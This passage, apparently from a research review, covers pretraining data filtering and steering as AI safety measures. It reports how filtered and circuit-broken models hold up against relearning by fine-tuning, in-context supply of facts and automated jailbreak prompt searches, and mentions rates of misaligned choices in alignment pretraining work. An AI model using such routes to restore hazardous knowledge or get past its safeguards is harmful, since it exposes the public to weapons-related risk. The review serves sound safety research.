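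The classifier has to run on every document, so it must use little compute. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared six classifiers in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). The most accurate one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, to judge each document. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 but needed too much compute to run on the whole collection, so they used a far smaller fine-tuned model that reached 0.94.

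Suppose 50 documents in a collection of 1,000 are hazardous. A classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 50 | 950 |
| Removed | 45 | 19 |
| Left for training | 5 | 931 |

Filtering cuts the hazardous share of the text from 5% to about 0.5%. It also removes 19 of the 950 harmless documents. That is only 2%, but a classifier tends to make its mistakes on subjects close to the hazardous one. If 100 of the harmless documents are about ordinary biology and all 19 mistakes fall among them, the model loses 19% of its ordinary biology documents. The filter also misses five hazardous documents, so a collection of 400 million documents with the same proportions would still contain 2 million hazardous ones.

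The trade-off is worse when hazardous documents are rare. If only 5 of the 1,000 documents were hazardous, the same classifier would remove 4 or 5 of them along with about 20 harmless ones, so more than 80% of the removed documents would be harmless.

Developers often prefer to filter out too much data rather than too little. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of an image generator's training data, explains that developers can always teach a model more later, but making it forget something is much harder.

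### Removing biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that used little enough compute to run on more than 400 million documents, so its first stage only looked for key terms. They had a language model list candidate terms and then confirm that each one pointed to hazardous biology on its own. They kept only terms with at least 40% of their appearances in hazardous papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained two or more of them.

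In tests on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test set. This is unsurprising, since the list includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics" as well as specific ones such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly".

The classifier in the optional second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same facts can appear online in other forms, so the team had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers as lectures, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those as well. They also set a very low threshold, rejecting a document if any passage scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1%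 to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with a main stage of 500 billion tokens of web text and a final stage of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. The strong filter used only the term list and removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents. To keep up the supply of science, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the term list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

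The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the completion test, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, without showing it the options together, and take the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on this test too.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | WMDP biology, reduced set | WMDP biology, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
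|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Terms | Terms (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Terms | Terms and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

All three filtered models scored at about chance level on the completion test. They still scored 9 or 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model that can compare the options can rule some out without knowing the subject.

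Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing practice with exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 further multiple-choice questions that had been screened with the term list. Both models gained about 2 points on hazardous biology, so the gap remained.

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter barely lowered it. The general average rose under the weak filter, almost entirely because of higher scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. This rise probably reflects the changed mix of training documents.

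### Attacking the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the most tamper-resistant safeguards that developers can add after training. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text is at right angles to what it was before, while its activity on harmless text barely changes. A second version also disturbs the model's internal activity during fine-tuning to draw out hidden knowledge and train against it.

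Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores further, and filtering did better on the completion test. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included 16 solved questions, but filtering usually held up better against an automated search for prompts to bring back the right answers.

The two approaches differed much more once the researchers changed the weights. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps of relearning. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology papers, more than ten times as much as models with the safeguards the team had added after training.

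A second test fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. General articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model expert virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. This is probably the study's best evidence that filtering and later suppression leave a model in different states.

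The filtered models did worse than models with circuit breaking against one tampering attack, which directly altered a model's internal activity while it answered multiple-choice questions. The attack failed on the completion test, so the researchers suspect that it improved the model's guessing without recovering knowledge.

An attacker who can run 100 training steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more for little extra money, so O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. But nobody has measured how much expert material an attacker would need.

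An attacker can also put the missing facts in the prompt instead of retraining the model. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, because filtering had removed facts about viruses but not the ability to read and reason about them. Circuit breaking interfered with that ability, and adding it to a filtered model gave better protection than filtering alone. None of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

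This is a serious gap for models that search the web while they work. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could usually find whatever a search tool can, so the model adds little. That is less convincing when the model can combine many sources faster than the person could. The same weakness can be useful to a company that controls access, because it could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

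To go further than filtering, the researchers also added documents with false information about hazardous biology to the final stage of training. This brought no clear improvement and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar with the test's vocabulary.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues filtered out data on a wider set of hazards, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each).

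They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Its scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

A drop of 2.9 points is much smaller than the falls in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model's score could have fallen by only 8.7 points. Chen and colleagues also picked a threshold that would spare harmless abilities, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what stricter filtering could achieve. Chen and colleagues also did not test how well the result would survive fine-tuning.

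Their most surprising result came from having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents that the small classifier flagged. They expected this to improve the filter, but the filtered model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered one. Claude had come first in an earlier comparison of classifiers on documents written by language models. Real web pages were probably different enough to make it less accurate.

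A developer can't rely on a classifier's score in a laboratory test to show that a filter works. The only sure way to find out is to train a model on the filtered data, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback.

Outsiders know much less about the filters that companies use in their products. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly notes that companies often omit how much data they removed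 when they publish descriptions of their models.

### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford measured how imprecise document filtering is. Their document classifier labelled 18% of the collection as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. It also missed medical tokens in many other documents, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one.

To filter tokens, Rathi and Radford needed a classifier that could judge a word in context, since "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program. They trained one that reads the text on both sides of each token, using labels derived from sparse autoencoder features. They compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods made the models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less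 harm to their predictions of biology text.

They also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how filtering changes with scale. Their main measure, the compute slowdown, compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that is equally bad at medicine. As unfiltered models receive more training, their loss on medical text falls roughly according to

L = a × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the unfiltered models. Suppose a filtered model uses computation C_f and ends with a medical loss of L_f. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss with

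C_b = (a / L_f)^(1/α)

and the slowdown is C_f / C_b.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-removal model after about 1/7,000 of the training computation.

These numbers can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in step with model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering was therefore about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, the equivalent is about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 for token removal is less certain than the figure of 30 for document filtering.

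The slowdown can sound more dramatic than the underlying change in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If α were 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a medical loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 19% higher. A 7,000-fold slowdown also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times more effort to restore the knowledge.

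Other tests confirmed that the models had lost a useful amount of medical knowledge. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. With token filtering, scores fell slightly on biology and not at all on other subjects. When another language model graded answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model. One answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, and another explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of air temperature.

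Such answers would be dangerous in a product, so a developer would want the model to decline. Token removal made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions.

### How quickly filtered models learn

Rathi and Radford tested relearning by measuring how much medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered baseline. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as an unfiltered model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

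RMU looked more thorough at first because its loss on medical text began about three times as high as the token-removal model's, but that loss dropped steeply within a few steps.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison on models of up to about 1 billion parameters and found smaller differences. They removed the most medical 20% of the text and applied RMU on top of document filtering. They also tested their own method for removing medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

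The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, the document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of 20 research papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models resisted 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers. A model can improve at that by picking up the style and vocabulary of research papers before it has learned many facts. The unfiltered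 model was also fairly easy to match, since it had trained on educational web pages and not specifically on medical papers. These token counts are therefore better for ranking methods than for estimating how long dangerous knowledge would take to restore.

Even if read only as a ranking, these results weaken the claim that filtering gets stronger with scale. The slowdown Rathi and Radford reported grows with model size, but the amount of text Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo document filtering fell slightly. A large filtered model may start further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still catch up as fast as a small one does, because larger models learn more from each example.

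The success of suppression also complicates the simple argument for filtering, that never having seen the material is the best possible protection. At the larger model size, adding suppression multiplied the text needed to relearn the material by 20 and hardly harmed general text prediction. Leaving material out of training doesn't by itself make it slow to learn later. The same question arises for models of genes and proteins, where *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on excluded viral genomes can improve some hazardous abilities.

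### Missed and mislabelled text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors among the method's main difficulties. A model may learn unwanted material from just a few passages that the filter misses. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from short quotations scattered through the English documents OpenAI trained it on.

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels. Raising the error rate even slightly above that made filtering much less effective, though each further increase did less additional harm.

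They respond by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text. A strict filter can remove nearly all the medical text and still leave some text on every other subject, from which a large enough model can learn those subjects. In their experiments, stricter filtering brought larger models closer to the ideal of knowing little about medicine and a lot about other subjects. It also made every model somewhat worse at everything, so the approach suits developers with plenty of spare data and computing power.

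Token classifiers have another advantage when good labels are scarce. Rathi and Radford used a weak token classifier's labels to train a stronger one, which made fewer mistakes than the weak one. When they did the same with document classifiers, the stronger one did worse than the weak one.

Random errors probably weaken filtering less than a real filter's errors would, though. A classifier trained only on English papers might miss every hazardous page in another language, leaving a coherent body of text that the model could learn the subject from. *Deep Ignorance* used an English-language collection, so it could not test this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats filtering across languages, and across media other than text, as an unsolved problem.

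Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse in more capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues' had 6.9 billion, so neither study can rule out a reversal in the far larger models that companies sell.

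### Losing useful knowledge

The other main objection is that useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. A narrow filter may leave enough general biology for a capable model to work out the dangerous parts, while a broad one removes knowledge that doctors and researchers need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, which makes this dilemma harder to avoid.

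Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage in their 1-billion-parameter models as the rise in loss on correct answers to test questions, compared with the unfiltered model. A higher loss means the model assigns the correct answers a lower probability.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

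General knowledge was almost unchanged, but both methods reduced knowledge of biology about a third as much as knowledge of medicine. By this measure, token filtering removed more medical knowledge than the other method but was no more selective. Rathi and Radford based their evidence for its precision on how well models predicted biology papers, so its advantage may depend on the test.

Some of this loss is avoidable. With O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter, the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score, partly because they replaced the removed documents with science documents that the classifier had marked as safe. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could also give the public a filtered model and reserve for vetted users one that is also trained on the sensitive material. Because filtering has most of its effect early in training, the company could make the second model by later training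 a copy of the filtered one on that material, instead of starting from scratch.

These remedies work less well when the same knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. A security engineer has to understand how an intrusion works in order to stop it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this overlap in cybersecurity as an open question for filtering.

A filter can also change a model in ways unrelated to its target. In 2022, OpenAI found that its filter for violent and sexual images had removed 14% of captions containing the word "woman" but only 6% of those containing "man". It also found that a model trained on the filtered images drew chief executives almost exclusively as men.

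## The case for keeping harmful text and steering the model afterwards

A developer can switch off a behaviour inside a model only if the model has a clear internal direction for it. Some researchers argue that filtering makes such directions harder to find. A model trained on very little abusive text may represent abuse poorly, so an edit meant to suppress abuse also affects unrelated behaviour. These researchers think developers should leave some harmful text in the pretraining data so that the model forms a distinct representation of it, then steer away from that representation when people use the model.

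Most of the evidence concerns toxic language, where understanding is worth keeping because a model that moderates a forum has to recognise an insult.

### Early evidence from toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered copies of C4, a public collection of web pages. They scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and removed documents above a chosen threshold. For one copy, they instead removed the documents scored as least toxic. They fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text, and separately measured how often it wrote toxic text when prompted.

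The table gives the average change relative to a model trained on all the documents.

| Documents removed | Share of documents left | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

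The strictest filter halved the model's toxic writing and reduced its recognition of toxic text by only about 5%, which many developers would accept. The loss varied between tests, though. The score fell from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames, a test of offensive posts, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest test, which used adversarial examples of hate speech. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for what the model missed in pretraining.

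The strictest filter also removed 39% of the documents, and losing that much text might make a model worse at many things. The model trained on the remaining text scored 2.7% lower on average on general question answering. However, a separate filter for low-quality writing removed more than half the documents and raised recognition of toxic text by 1.8%, so the loss of data alone probably doesn't explain the result.

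Longpre and colleagues advised developers that pretraining should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text, since other methods can later reduce how much toxic text the model writes. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text.

### How entangled a feature is

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran that test, starting from a theory about why it might work. The theory builds on superposition, the overlap between feature directions. The researchers measured a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other feature:

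E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here v_i and v_j are feature directions of length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value is there to count interference between opposite directions, where pushing one feature down pushes the other up. The pathogen and vaccine directions in the earlier two-dimensional example have an entanglement of 0.6.

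If a model has N features in M dimensions, and N is larger than M, then its most entangled feature must satisfy

E ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For three features in two dimensions, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5. Three evenly spread directions reach it, each with an entanglement of 0.5. A model could also place two directions 20 degrees apart and the third almost perpendicular to both. The third feature's entanglement would then be only 0.17, while that of the other two would rise to 0.94. One feature can therefore be easy to edit even when there are more features than dimensions, but this makes other features harder to edit.

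Li and colleagues suspected that common features get the better positions. To test this, they built a transformer with four layers and a four-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on data from three random processes, each cycling through the same four symbols according to its own rules. This gave the model 3 × 4 = 12 features to store in four dimensions, and a bound of √(8/44), or about 0.43.

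They then made one of the three processes rarer than the others, by varying amounts, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Features from the common processes had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum. Features from the rare process were more entangled, but the difference shrank as that process's share of the data grew. The experiment supports the idea that scarcity makes a feature harder to isolate, but it doesn't show that extra data can make a feature less entangled than average.

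### Training on 4chan

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, which served as nearly clean text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. They trained each version twice.

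The added text did little harm to general ability. At an equal number of training tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall.

The researchers next looked for toxicity inside the models. Each of Olmo's 24 attention layers has 16 heads, which work in parallel. For each head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only that head's activity. They used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

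Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More usefully, the 25% model had more heads with high accuracy, so steering can concentrate on those heads and leave the rest alone. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 25% model.

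These results fit the theory but don't confirm it. Li and colleagues did not calculate entanglement in Olmo, which would require knowing the directions of the model's other features. A more accurate probe shows that toxicity is easier to detect, but the toxicity direction could still overlap with that of a useful feature.

### Toxicity after steering

Li and colleagues steered the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activity of selected attention heads along a chosen direction while the model generates text. They steered the 30 best heads at three strengths. They gave the models 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the outputs, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also measured the loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering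 damaged the model.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
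| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic at every steering strength, and much less toxic on ToxiGen.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is slightly unfair, because strong steering did more damage to the 10% model, raising its loss by 0.61 compared with 0.28 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare versions with similar loss, such as the 10% model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

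The 10% model had a clearer advantage when steering was gentler. With weak steering, it was about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean model with medium steering, and its loss was lower. The 4chan text therefore helped in this experiment, but how much it helped depends on the test and on how much damage a developer will tolerate.

Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased to 10%, then rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues expect developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment, and don't offer 10% as a general rule.

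### Other ways to reduce toxicity

If toxic text helps a model represent toxicity better, methods other than steering should also benefit. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO and prompting the model for respectful output. They also compared two earlier methods that label the pretraining text with its toxicity, either as a number or in words, and then prompt the model for text with a harmless label.

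| Training data and method | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Numerical toxicity labels | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Toxicity labels in words | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
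| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The DPO result is the strongest support for the general argument. Adding 4chan text more than halved toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO, at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning gained very little from it. DPO might have made more use of the model's knowledge of toxicity because it shows the model examples of what to avoid as well as what to write, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

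They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The steered models differed by only 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

A commercial developer would face different conditions, because the models were small and trained on little text by current standards, and the data came from two extremes. An ordinary collection of web pages contains more abuse than C4, so moderate filtering might leave enough for a clear representation of toxicity. Li and colleagues also steered attention heads rather than SAE features, so their work doesn't show that an SAE would find cleaner toxicity features in the 10% model. Anyone who can remove the steering gets a model that is more toxic than the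 clean one.

A developer might instead make the model's representation of toxicity more distinct after pretraining. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes a method that selects attention heads by their causal effect on toxic output, rather than by correlation as earlier methods did. It then fine-tunes the model to concentrate toxicity in those heads, which makes later steering more precise. If this works on models trained on clean text, there is less reason to add toxic text in pretraining.

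### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

The models in the 4chan experiment took toxic posts as input and were also trained to predict them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They trained a nearly finished Olmo 1B on 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter.

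The researchers trained one version on the posts in the usual way. In a second, they masked the loss on sentences that a classifier had marked as toxic or possibly toxic. The model still had to predict the harmless sentences that followed, so understanding the toxic ones helped. In a third, they went further and penalised the model for giving high probability to definitely toxic words.

The researchers then used probes to test how well each model's internal activity distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones. The version with ordinary training recognised toxicity better than the original Olmo but wrote much more of it. Both selective versions recognised toxicity better still and wrote far less of it. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences brought no improvement in recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic sentences rather than familiarity with Reddit. The penalty also made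 the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on facts about the invented authors from TOFU but masked the loss on their names. The model then used an author's name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2%.

Rathi and Radford used loss masking for the opposite purpose, to keep models from learning about medicine. They masked the medical content, while Wang and colleagues left the facts about each author unmasked.

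For toxic language, selective training could offer a better compromise than adding 4chan posts in the ordinary way, since the model would learn to understand toxic language without becoming as toxic. However, Wang and colleagues did not steer their models, so we don't yet know whether better recognition would also make steering easier.

### Refusing questions on an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford got a different result when they tested whether a model that had learned no medicine could recognise and refuse medical questions. If ignorance always made a model harder to control, this model should have struggled to recognise the questions, and so to refuse them.

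Researchers trained probes to distinguish medical from non-medical tokens, using about 2 million labelled tokens. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. Small models trained with token filtering did somewhat worse, but the gap closed in larger models.

For the refusal test, they fine-tuned chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to respond normally to everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. They then tested the models on new requests of both kinds, repeated the training with three random seeds, and had another language model identify the refusals.

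The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly because it learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse, and it refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

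That failure may be partly due to how the researchers taught refusal. When they trained the models to produce a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused everyday requests. Overall, it did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model, though token removal still did best.

### Why medicine and toxicity might differ

Rathi and Radford think the two sets of results are compatible. After token removal, a model has never been trained on most medical words, so it can refuse a health question simply because the words are unfamiliar, whatever they mean. Abuse is harder to recognise this way because it often consists of ordinary words. Every word in "You people should go home" appears many times in clean text, so the model has to detect the hostility from how the words work together.

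If this explanation is right, a model that relies on unfamiliarity should be able to tell medicine from other subjects but not one branch of medicine from another, since both are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this with papers on neurology and infectious disease. Models trained with token filtering were about as good as the unfiltered model at telling either subject from non-medical text. They were substantially worse than the unfiltered model at telling the two subjects apart, and also worse than the document-filtered model.

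The refusal results mostly fit this explanation as well. Token removal should create the sharpest boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text, because the other two methods let the model read many medical words. Neither of those methods improved refusals. The explanation doesn't account for why the document-filtered model did much better with a refusal token than with a sentence.

The evidence is still indirect. The test that showed a weakness of token filtering was on branches of medicine, not toxic language, and used models with only 61 million parameters. A direct test would use the same method to remove toxic words or passages from the training data, then train the model to refuse abusive requests. Refusal is also easier than steering, because a model can refuse as soon as it recognises the subject, while steering has to remove the toxicity and keep the rest of the answer intact.

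If the explanation is right, developers who filter training data could train a model to refuse all medical questions, but they would have trouble making it refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering questions about neurology. The model might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects it knows little about. Everyday requests like those in Alpaca would probably not reveal that problem.

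### Experiments from 2026

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, came close to repeating the 4chan experiment on a larger scale, with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. But they used a language model to rewrite harmful pages so that they explained the danger, and to turn the worst pages into requests followed by refusals. In some runs they also inserted a tag that marked text as potentially unsafe.

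This material was introduced at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or not at all, and the models trained only on safe text until then. Before any later fine-tuning, the model trained entirely on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful requests.

The tags could be used to control the model's output. As the model wrote, a search procedure tracked several possible continuations and dropped any that made the unsafe tag a likely next token. This worked best in models trained with the tags from the start. Probes on the final layer also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in those models, much as Li and colleagues would predict.

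Without that procedure, the safest models were those that received the material after 20% or 60% of training, so the model with the clearest representation was not always the safest. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of harmful subject matter, because the model trained only on safe text also lacked the explanations and the refusals, and the absence of either could explain its worse behaviour.

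*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how training text about AI affects whether a model chooses misaligned actions. It compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, with and without extra text meant to encourage aligned behaviour. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option on one set of questions, before any chat training.

| When the alignment text was added | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
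|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| From the start | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| In a middle stage | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| In continued pretraining | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Filtering helped in the first three cases. When the alignment text came only in continued pretraining, the unfiltered model did better, and it did better again on a second set of questions, with a rate of 0.6% against 1.5% for the filtered model. The last row is consistent with the idea that earlier exposure to bad examples makes later correction easier, but the middle-stage result suggests the opposite. Adding alignment text made a much bigger difference than filtering did. Even the worst result with it, 9.2%, was less than a third of the rate with filtering alone.

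## The case for using features to guide training

A feature can detect a subject well even if switching it off barely changes what the model says about that subject. Farrell and colleagues' natural-selection feature fired on the right kind of text, but ablating it had no noticeable effect on the model's answers. A developer who only wanted to find text about evolution could still use it. Some researchers therefore think features are most useful before or during training, when a developer can still decide what the model learns. Others train the model to store a capability in parameters that they can later delete, which doesn't require finding features.

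### Labelling words with features

To filter single words, Rathi and Radford needed text in which every token was labelled medical or non-medical. Such labels are harder to find for tokens than for documents, so they got theirs from an SAE with about 16,000 features that Google had published for Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each feature, and another decided whether the description was medical. After discarding features whose descriptions scored poorly in an automatic check, they had 600 left.

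They then ran text through Gemma and labelled it in two steps:

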